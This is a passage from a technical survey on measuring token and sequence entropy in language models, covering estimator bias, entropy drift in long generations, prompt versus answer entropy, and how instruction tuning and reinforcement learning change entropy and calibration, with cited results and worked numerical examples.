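| Output begins with | Probability | Sum of token entropies | Surprisal of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.711 | 3.689 |
| Weighted average | | 0.464 | 0.464 |

No single output gives 0.464 under either method. An unbiased estimate matches the true value on average over many samples, but the estimate from one sample can be far from that value.

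The sum of token entropies is less noisy here, with a standard deviation of 0.416 nats compared with 1.075 for surprisal. It uses the full distribution at each step, so the only randomness comes from which prefixes the model writes. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate the entropy of the next few tokens and reports very low variance with only two to four sampled continuations. Using the full distribution also adds little computation, because the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports that, for a related measure of how far two models' distributions differ, using all of these probabilities leaves the overall runtime complexity unchanged.

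However, the sum of token entropies can be a noisier estimate of sequence entropy than the surprisal. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 1/3 and one possible continuation, or B, with probability 2/3 and two equally likely continuations. All three outputs then have a probability of 1/3, so the surprisal of each is 1.099 nats, which equals the sequence entropy. The sum of token entropies is 0.637 nats after A and 1.330 nats after B.

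The theorem requires random sampling from the same distributions whose entropies are summed. Greedy decoding breaks this condition. In the original two-step model, it always picks A, so the sum is always 0.325 nats and never includes the entropy after B.

Huang and colleagues used the theorem to adapt Whisper, a speech recognition model, to each recording by lowering the model's sequence entropy. Earlier methods generated one greedy transcription, ran the model over it with teacher forcing and lowered the token entropies along it. But adjusting the model also changes which transcriptions it tends to produce, and a calculation along one fixed transcription leaves out that effect. On speech with ten kinds of background noise, the average word error rate was 22.53 per cent without adaptation, 21.91 per cent with the greedy method and 20.77 per cent with the full calculation using 16 random transcriptions.

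A version that used beam search gave the best result, 19.15 per cent. Beam search keeps the most probable transcriptions it finds instead of sampling at random, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge makes the estimate biased. An unbiased estimate of sequence entropy is therefore not necessarily the most useful one for a given task.

### Supplied text and averages over length

The theorem fails for supplied text because prefixes don't occur at the same rates as in text the model generates. If the supplied text begins with B, the entropy at the second step is 1.386 nats, ten times the expected value of 0.139. The two token entropies add up to 1.711 nats, compared with a sequence entropy of 0.464. Averaging over many supplied texts doesn't help unless they follow the model's distribution. If half of them begin with B, the average sum is 0.325 + 0.693 = 1.018 nats.

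The value of 1.386 is the correct entropy for the next token after B, but it does not measure how uncertain the model is about its output as a whole, because the model itself would write B only one time in ten.

Dividing by length causes a different problem, because real answers vary in length and length can be related to uncertainty. If every output has the same length, the mean token entropy is an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy divided by that length. In the two-step model, it averages 0.232 nats, half of 0.464. Suppose instead that answers beginning with A stop after one token, while those beginning with B still have two. The sequence entropy is still 0.464 nats and the average length is 1.1 tokens, which gives 0.422 nats per token. But the mean token entropy is 0.325 for answers beginning with A and 0.856 for those beginning with B, and the average weighted by probability is only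 0.378. The uncertain answers are longer, so dividing by length reduces their contribution.

Practice often departs from the theorem in several ways at once. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, decodes greedily, stops after at most 128 tokens and averages the token entropies of each answer. The paper presents its entropy plots only as auxiliary analysis. Such a mean may still be useful for comparing models or ranking answers, but tests have to show this, because the theorem does not support treating the mean as an estimate of sequence entropy.

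### Entropy drift in long generations

Token entropy also changes when a model's context contains a lot of its own text. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared a model's average surprisal on human text with its entropy on text it had generated. The two should be nearly equal if the model closely matches human language. They prompted each model with real text, generated more than 500 continuations and measured the entropy of the 700th word to approximate the long-run value.

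The table gives both quantities as exponentials, the scale of perplexity, with the gap converted to nats:

| Model | Human text | Own text | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

The LSTMs are recurrent networks. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's validation data, so Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles in its place.

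A model can have a low loss on human text and still drift in this way. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that follows the true distribution but has a small chance at each step of switching permanently to random words. If the chance is one in a thousand, about 63 per cent of its generations have switched after 1,000 steps. Human text never contains the switch, so teacher forcing would barely reveal the fault.

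Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison on four families of base models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of human text, and for stories and code the context also included the original writing prompt or problem. For each model and dataset, Cao and colleagues used 5,000 examples and generated up to 1,024 tokens per example. Surprisal on the human text stayed roughly constant or fell slightly with position, while entropy on the generated text kept rising.

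They explain the rise with a simple model of errors. Occasionally a language model generates a token that it saw only once in training. With that token in the prefix, its later predictions become flatter, and the risk of this happening accumulates with every step. More training data reduces the risk by an amount that depends on how quickly token frequencies fall. If the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of generating a once-seen token is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where *m* is the number of training tokens. Under this formula, ten times more data cuts the chance to 46 per cent of its former value when α is 1.5, but makes no difference when α is 1.

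Cao and colleagues measured α on each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with the rate at which the gap between entropy and surprisal shrank in larger models:

| Dataset | Predicted | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. So for ordinary prose, larger base models drift about as fast as smaller ones. The agreement with the theory is only approximate, and three datasets are too few to establish it, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

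Cao and colleagues generated text with the full models but computed log-probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits per weight. This may slightly inflate the measured entropy, because averaging one model's surprisals over text from a slightly different model overstates the entropy of the model that wrote it. The mismatch might add to the gap, but it does not obviously explain why the gap widens over hundreds of tokens.

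The drift makes entropy harder to interpret as a sign of doubt about an answer. In a base model, a long answer may have a higher mean entropy than a short one because the text has started to degrade, even if the question was no harder. Low entropy is not a reliable sign of quality either. Cao and colleagues describe low-entropy samples in general as repetitive or copied from the training data. Among the samples they print from Qwen2.5-14B, an excerpt with an entropy of 0.068 nats describes an episode of *The Office* in standard encyclopedia wording, the passages that are both readable and original are at about 2.5 nats, and an excerpt at 7.606 nats is a jumble of characters and broken code.

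Lower temperatures reduce the drift, but they also increase surprisal on human text, because the model gives less probability to unusual but valid continuations. Instruction tuning had the same two effects in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested, and in the largest it reduced entropy to below surprisal on human text. Llama 3 was an exception because the gap grew after instruction tuning, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration.

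## Uncertainty at prompt tokens and at answer tokens

A single forward pass over a chat gives token entropies for both the user's message and the model's reply. Entropy in the message (prompt-token entropy) measures the model's uncertainty about what a user might type, while entropy in the reply (generated-token entropy) measures its uncertainty about what it might write.

### One exchange, position by position

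Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The entropy concerns something different at each position:

| Text so far ends with | Next token | What the entropy concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the" | "capital" | What the user will ask about |
| "What is the capital of" | "Australia" | Which place the user will name |
| "Australia?" | Marker that ends the user's turn | Whether the user has finished |
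| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | "The" | How the answer will open |
| "The capital of" | "Australia" | Whether the answer will repeat the user's wording |
| "Australia is" | "Canberra" | Which city the answer will name |
| "Canberra" | "." | Whether the sentence will go on |
| "Canberra." | Marker that ends the assistant's turn | Whether the answer will stop |

Only the entropy after "Australia is" directly measures the model's doubt between Canberra and, say, Sydney. The entropy after "What is the capital of" may be much higher, because the user could name any of about 200 countries, but it would be just as high in a model that knew every capital.

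### Predictable requests and answerable questions

Mean prompt-token entropy measures how predictable a request's wording is, not how hard the request is to answer. "What will the price of gold be a year from today?" is an ordinary sentence, but the answer can't be known yet. An oddly worded request to add two and two may have high entropy at many positions and still be easy to answer.

Prompt-token entropy is also limited as a measure because each prediction uses only the tokens up to that position. For example, two 20-token questions might differ only in the last token, which names a famous composer in one and an obscure composer in the other. The first 19 entropies are identical, whatever the model knows about either composer. The twentieth can differ, but it measures uncertainty about the token after the name, and it is only one of the 20 values in the mean.

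Surprisal does depend on which name occurred, so the obscure composer would raise the perplexity of the question. Even so, the perplexity of a question predicts wrong answers much less well than the perplexity of the answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* gives AUROCs for both with Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

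| Benchmark | Perplexity of the question | Perplexity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.591 | 0.751 |
| SciQ | 0.601 | 0.715 |
| GSM8K | 0.540 | 0.655 |

The scores for questions are slightly above chance, perhaps because rare names are both harder to predict and harder to answer questions about.

The paper also tests the summed surprisal of the question, under the name "predictive entropy". On GSM8K, the sum has an AUROC of 0.664, well above the 0.540 for perplexity. Perplexity differs mainly in that it divides by length, so the sum probably works by ranking long problems as harder. On TriviaQA, the two measures have almost the same AUROC (0.593 for the sum and 0.591 for perplexity).

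### Prompt loss masking

Instruction tuning gives another reason to be careful with prompt-token entropy. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a thesis, defines the usual loss as the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the instruction:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and $y_t$ is token *t* of the answer. The sum covers only answer tokens, which is called prompt loss masking. If a model gave "Australia" a probability of 0.001 after "What is the capital of", that token would add 6.9 nats to the loss in pretraining but nothing in instruction tuning with a masked prompt.

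Training on answers still changes the predictions within the prompt, because all positions share the same weights and the answer tokens depend on the network's internal states at the prompt positions. But nothing in the loss keeps those predictions close to what users type.

Some developers include the prompt in the loss. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the loss to instructions as well as answers. In the best case, this more than doubled the score on AlpacaEval 1.0, a benchmark of replies to open-ended requests. It helped most when the training data had long instructions with short answers, or when there were few training examples. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting and do not propose the method as a general replacement for masking the prompt.

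*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and answer tokens separate weights in the loss. A prompt weight of zero is ordinary masking, and equal weights give the loss that Shi and colleagues used. The experiments cover 525 models trained with different weights. Developers can choose different weights, so two chat models might answer equally well but have different prompt-token entropies, and an entropy threshold chosen for one might not suit the other.

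### Three readings of last-token entropy

"Last-token entropy" can refer to the end of the prompt, the end of the answer, or the point where the model states the fact in question. In the exchange about Australia, assumed but plausible probabilities give three very different values:

| Position | Possible next tokens | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | "The" 0.9, "Canberra" 0.1 | 0.325 |
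| Just before the city | "Canberra" 0.6, "Sydney" 0.4 | 0.673 |
| End of the answer | End marker 0.99, "It" 0.01 | 0.056 |

At the end of the prompt, the model is choosing between two ways to open the reply. At the end of the answer, it is almost certain to stop, and it could be just as certain if it had named Sydney. Only the middle value measures uncertainty about the city. It is taken at "is" because the distribution at "Canberra" already predicts the full stop.

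In free text, someone has to find the token that carries the answer, and a long reply may contain several. Goncharov and colleagues avoided this problem by using one-token answers to choose training examples. In their experiments, the entropy of that token separated right from wrong answers increasingly well during the first half of training, then less well. The usefulness of entropy therefore depends on how the model was trained, even when it is measured at the right token.

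Reasoning before the answer further complicates the measurement. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied five models that answer questions about images, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They measured entropy at the final answer's tokens, with normal reasoning and after adding an uninformative line of reasoning that discouraged the model from writing its own.

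Cutting the reasoning short raised the entropy for all five models on all four benchmarks with reported entropies, even where accuracy improved. On CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding, Video-R1's entropy rose from 0.15 to 4.13 while its accuracy went from 72.7 to 73.0 per cent. A likely explanation is that once an option appears in the reasoning, the model only repeats it in the final answer, so the answer's entropy is low whether or not the reasoning was sound.

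Entropy also differed greatly between models. On CV-Bench with normal reasoning, SpaceR had an entropy of 10.86 and was right 78.1 per cent of the time, more often than Video-R1. Using a threshold to mark high-entropy answers as doubtful would have flagged the more accurate model.

### A missing template suffix

A chat template's suffix is the marker or markers that open the assistant's turn. With the suffix included, the entropy at the end of the prompt in the example above is 0.325 nats.

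Suppose the supplied text instead stops at the question mark. The user might be finished or might also ask for the population. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the marker that ends the user's turn and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 50 tokens that would continue the message, the entropy is 2.238 nats. This is almost seven times the original value, although the model's knowledge of Australia has not changed.

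A missing suffix can also lower the entropy. The text may include the marker that ends the user's turn but not the one that opens the assistant's. In a single exchange, the template always puts the opening marker next. If the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to that marker and 0.001 to one other token, the entropy is 0.008 nats. The actual entropy may be higher, because masking can also cover the template's markers, in which case instruction tuning doesn't directly train the model to predict them.

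Prompts with different suffixes could therefore show large differences in entropy solely because of formatting. A simple check is to list the most probable tokens at the final position and see whether they are plausible ways to begin a reply.

### First tokens and written answers

Even with the right template, the first answer token may be a poor guide to the answer. Many benchmarks have scored multiple-choice questions by taking the most probable option letter at this position as the model's choice. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this letter matched the option that six instruction-tuned models gave in their written answers. The questions came from the knowledge benchmark MMLU and a set of 414 survey questions about public issues. A trained classifier identified the option in each written answer.

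On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

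First-token answers and written answers can be about equally accurate and still differ on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracies differ by less than one point, but the answers differ on about one question in seven.

On the survey questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2 per cent. Refusals were a major cause, but a considerable share was unrelated to safety. Replies also opened with phrases such as "Sure", which put the option letter later in the text. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six but did not eliminate it.

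The first token was also sensitive to irrelevant parts of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues added a formatting example whose answer was C, the first-token method chose C about 85 per cent of the time for Llama 2 70B. With the instruction to start with a letter but no example, it chose C 32.1 per cent of the time. With the formatting example, the model's written answers were more evenly spread than its first-token choices.

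The study compared choices rather than entropies, but the same problem affects entropy. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.03 and "A" 0.02. The entropy over all tokens is 0.232 nats, which mostly reflects confidence about the opening word. Keeping only the letters and rescaling their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.673 nats. Neither figure measures the model's uncertainty about which letter it will write after "Sure".

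*Look at the Text* (2024) followed up by changing the wording and format of multiple-choice questions. Written answers were more robust to these changes than first-token choices. Mistral was the only tested model in which the two agreed, and there they were about equally robust. The paper strongly cautions against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

Both studies used models that are now old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger Llama 2 models, so newer models may follow formatting instructions better. However, models that reason before answering generate much more text between their first token and the answer.

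### Skipping to the first meaningful token

One remedy is to measure entropy where the content of the answer begins. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, generate one greedy answer and skip whitespace, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". At the first remaining token, they rescale the 100 largest probabilities to add up to 1, compute the entropy *H* and turn it into a confidence score:

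$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. If two tokens each have half the probability, the score is 1 − 0.693/4.605, or 0.85.

They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The main comparison was semantic agreement, which samples ten more answers and counts the share that mean the same as the greedy one. The average AUROCs for predicting correct answers were:

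| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence needs about one eleventh as much generation as semantic agreement. It had a statistically significant advantage in AUROC in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. Combining them raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, which suggests that both measure much the same thing.

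This result does not contradict the work on multiple-choice questions. Short factual answers often begin with the name itself, and the method skips some of the openings that can come before it. The method would still fail on a reply that begins "The capital of Australia is" if the program took "The" as the first meaningful token. Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short answers in English and do not expect the score to detect errors that the model makes with high confidence.

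Entropy also becomes a weaker sign of error after a wrong answer has begun. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) compares the first token of each false passage with the tokens that follow it. Of the measures tested, entropy separated the first false tokens best, but it performed worse at later positions. This might happen because the start of a wrong name can make the rest predictable. Entropy may be high before "Syd", but "ney" is almost certain to follow.

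### Estimates before the answer begins

Estimating uncertainty before the model writes anything would save the computation needed for a long answer, and a system could use the estimate to decide when to look up documents or use a larger model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* proposes a method called Internal Confidence, which prompts the model with a yes-or-no question about whether it can answer the original question accurately. The simplest score, P(Yes), is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the last position.

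Internal Confidence also computes this probability from the network's internal states at earlier layers and tokens, then takes a weighted average. The weights fall rapidly with distance from the last layer and last token. Across layers, the last layer has about 72 per cent of the weight and the second-to-last about 27 per cent. The method needs no training.

The average AUROCs over TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K were:

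| Model | Question perplexity | Question surprisal, summed | P(Yes) | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.555 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.671 |

Internal Confidence had the best average for the two larger models, but not the best score on every benchmark. On GSM8K, summed surprisal beat it for Phi-3-mini (0.636 against 0.539) and narrowly for Llama (0.661 against 0.657). P(Yes), which asks the model about its own ability, had AUROCs of only 0.396 to 0.433 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The models therefore tended to be more confident about the questions they got wrong.

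Uncertainty estimates were usually better when made after the model answered than before. For Qwen2.5 14B, Internal Confidence, which is computed before the answer, scored 0.719 on TriviaQA and 0.626 on SciQ, while the perplexity of the answer scored 0.751 and 0.715. On GSM8K, Internal Confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.668 against 0.655, and took 0.3 seconds per question instead of 9.8.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict this label from the network's internal state at one token, either the last of the prompt or the last of the answer.

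The probes applied at the end of short answers predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Those applied at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse. These AUROCs measure how well the probes predict semantic entropy, not how well they predict wrong answers.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probes' predictions changed when Llama 2 7B was given a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. In this test, the probes read the end of the model's answer. With the passages, accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probes' predictions fell too, although the probes had never trained on questions with such passages.

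For longer answers, the probes often worked best on middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which in a full sentence is often a matter of grammar or wording. This would explain why the internal state at the end of a prompt can contain information about the coming answer that token entropy at the same position does not reflect.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the network computes token probabilities from its internal state, so the probabilities cannot contain more information than the state does. In one of their examples, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, but its internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Reading this information from the state, however, requires a trained probe or some other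 tool, while entropy can be calculated directly from the token probabilities.

The "naive entropy" baseline that Kossen and colleagues used is the average surprisal per token over ten sampled answers. On unfamiliar tasks, it detected wrong answers better than the probes did, but it required ten extra generations. Neither their study nor the work on Internal Confidence tests Shannon entropy at the end of the prompt, so their results do not show how well that simplest measure would do.

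A predictor that sees only the prompt may also learn about types of question rather than what the model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) note in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a guess is right at least half the time on two-option questions, but almost never on open ones. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising the format. It can also learn that a model is weak in history and mark every history question as doubtful. Kossen and colleagues found a likely case of the format shortcut in their own data, where a biomedical benchmark with many yes-or-no questions gave unusually high AUROCs even in early layers.

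Seo and colleagues estimate the effect by taking a predictor's full score and subtracting the score it could achieve from information about the question alone. If a predictor scored 0.75 and question information alone gave 0.70, only 0.05 would come from information about the model. This assumes that the two contributions add up, which is an approximation. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on question information, a shortcut that fails when the mix of questions changes. The summed surprisal of GSM8K problems may be another example, since it depends partly on a problem's length, which is the same for every model.

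## Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning

Further training can lower a model's token entropies without making its answers more accurate. Low entropy may therefore be a weaker sign of a reliable answer in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. On a question with two options, that probability gives an entropy of 0.500 nats. If further training raises the probability to 0.98 but the model is still right 80 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.098 nats and the model has become overconfident.

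The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after further training. The comparison covers one model, now several generations old, and one question format.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answers. Entropy fell during this training, and larger drops correlated with worse calibration, though they may not have caused it. As a side effect, entropy also fell at prompt positions, and it fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others.

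Training can worsen a model's calibration without making entropy worse at ranking its answers. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 0.8 on one two-option question and 0.6 on another, and training then doubles all the logits. The probabilities rise to 0.94 and 0.69, and the entropies fall from 0.500 and 0.673 nats to 0.224 and 0.617. Both answers now look more certain than they should, but the second still has the higher entropy. If training doubled the logits on every two-option question, the AUROC would not change, but any fixed entropy threshold would need to be reset.

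### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much tuning narrows a model's predictions over whole replies. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the entropy per token:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N})}{N}\right)$$

Here $H(Y_{1:N})$ is the sequence entropy of an output of *N* tokens. Like perplexity, the branching factor gives an equivalent number of equally likely tokens at each step, but it uses the entropy of the model's own output instead of the surprisal of a given text.

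In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories and prompts made of random characters. The researchers sampled 50 outputs for each prompt at temperature 1.

Base models had branching factors roughly two to five times those of their tuned versions, a difference of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 (2.48 to 0.18 nats). Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. Its effect was mildest in OLMo-2, an openly documented model family.

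The gap was largest on the random-character prompts, where the base model's branching factor was up to ten times the tuned model's. These prompts have no correct continuation, so the tuned model's lower entropy on them can't come from better knowledge. It must come from something else the model learned in tuning, such as a standard way to reply to a puzzling message.

Two features of the measurement affect the size of these gaps. The tuned models received their prompts in a chat template, so the comparison combines the effects of weights and formatting. Yang and colleagues also calculated entropy after top-p truncation, which kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach at least 90 per cent of the probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.92 and 80 others have 0.001 each. The full entropy is 0.629 nats, but the truncated entropy is zero because only the top token remains.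 The published ratios might therefore differ from those for the full vocabulary.

Temperature matters even more. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on science and mathematics questions from MMLU and had them reason before each answer. In the table below, the branching factors and the first accuracy column are for a temperature of 0.6 with the same truncation, and the second accuracy column is for a temperature of 1 without truncation.

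| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy, temperature 0.6 | Accuracy, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% |

At this temperature, the gap between base and tuned models is only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token. The 70B base model and the 8B tuned model have the same branching factor, but their accuracies differ by 15 points. The same entropy therefore indicates very different reliability in the two models.

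Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern in the accuracy columns to the narrower distribution of tuned models, which leaves fewer poor tokens to sample at high temperature. The 70B results fit this explanation well, since the tuned model loses 2.6 points at temperature 1 and the base model loses 14.5. The evidence is weaker at 8B, where the tuned model still loses 12.5 points.

A single average also leaves out where in the output the uncertainty occurs. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two models that write two tokens each. One chooses between two equally likely tokens at both steps. The other chooses among four equally likely tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but their entropies at the first token are 0.693 and 1.386 nats.

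### Which stage of tuning narrows the distribution

Most developers release only the finished model, so it is hard to attribute the narrowing to a particular stage of training. OLMo-2's intermediate versions are also available, and Yang and colleagues measured them on story writing after fine-tuning on example replies and again after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

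In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for fine-tuning. A separate set of openly released models resembled the smaller OLMo-2. Fine-tuning lowered their branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest outputs avoided part of this narrowing. The effect of each stage therefore depends on the training recipe, so it is hard to predict a model's entropy just from knowing that it was instruction-tuned.

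Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model has low entropy. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write replies, with the tuned 8B version supplying one word wherever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor fell quickly after them.

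This supports the idea that a few words can make the rest of a base model's output predictable. It doesn't establish that stock openings account for the whole difference, because the small model supplied words exactly where the large model's uncertainty was highest, and the branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, even without intervention.

The branching factor fell with length in both base and tuned models, even on the random-character prompts. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the context with random tokens, it jumped and then fell again as the model continued its own text. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that entropy rose in base models. The results may differ because top-p truncation removes most of the unlikely tokens to which Cao and colleagues attribute the rise.

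Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when models received unexpected information in the middle of a task. They gave models a task, a partial plan and a message about what had happened next. The branching factor was higher after messages that invalidated part of the plan, or after random noise, than after a message that all was going as expected. The increase was smaller in heavily tuned models, so tuning may lower both the usual level of entropy and how much it rises after a surprise.

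### Fine-tuning models that are already tuned

Entropy changes much less when training starts from an instruction-tuned model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* starts from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B and trains each on about 25,000 mathematics examples. It compares the mean entropy of answers on twelve benchmarks after four training methods.

For Llama, the differences in entropy were modest and varied across benchmarks. The method most likely to lower entropy was Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which scales the training signal for each token by the probability the model already gives it. This is plausible because the scaling reinforces tokens that are already likely and gives little weight to unlikely ones. The differences for the larger Qwen model were not uniformly large either.

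Among the versions of the smaller Qwen model, the original generally had the highest entropy, although the size of the gap varied by benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks outside mathematics from 47.3 to 41.1 per cent, so it tended to become more certain while getting more of these questions wrong. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to 25.7 per cent but changed entropy only modestly. Neither case supports treating a change in entropy after training as a change in knowledge.

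### Entropy loss under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes entropy according to which tokens it makes more likely. The analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) begins with the effect of a small change in the logits. If $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the logit of token *i*, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i(\ln p_i + H)\,\Delta z_i$$

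Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy if the token's surprisal is below the current entropy, and raises the entropy if its surprisal is above it. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. A has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and adding 0.1 to its logit lowers the entropy by about 0.02 nats. B has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, and adding 0.1 to its logit raises the entropy by about the same amount.

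During training, the logit changes depend on the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers concentrates the distribution if they tend to be answers the model was already likely to give, and spreads it out if they tend to be unlikely ones. Models usually start this training with some ability, so the first case is probably more common, which would explain why entropy so often falls.

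*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, linked the change in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. This covariance is positive when likely tokens also have high advantages. According to *PEAR* (2025), the same work shows that updates to tokens with both high probability and high advantage systematically reduce entropy.

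The settings of the training algorithm also affect entropy. Common algorithms limit how far a single update can move a token's probability. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses settings under which the algorithm stops rewarding an increase once a token reaches 1.28 times its old probability. A token at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.0128, but a token above about 0.78 can never reach it, because no probability can exceed 1. The upper limit therefore restrains unlikely tokens, which tends to reduce entropy. The matching limit on decreases has the opposite effect, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Two developers could train the same model on the same problems and get different entropies because they chose different limits.

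Falling entropy can also accompany real improvement. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an empirical formula from earlier work that relates performance *R* to entropy *H*:

$$R = -a e^H + b$$

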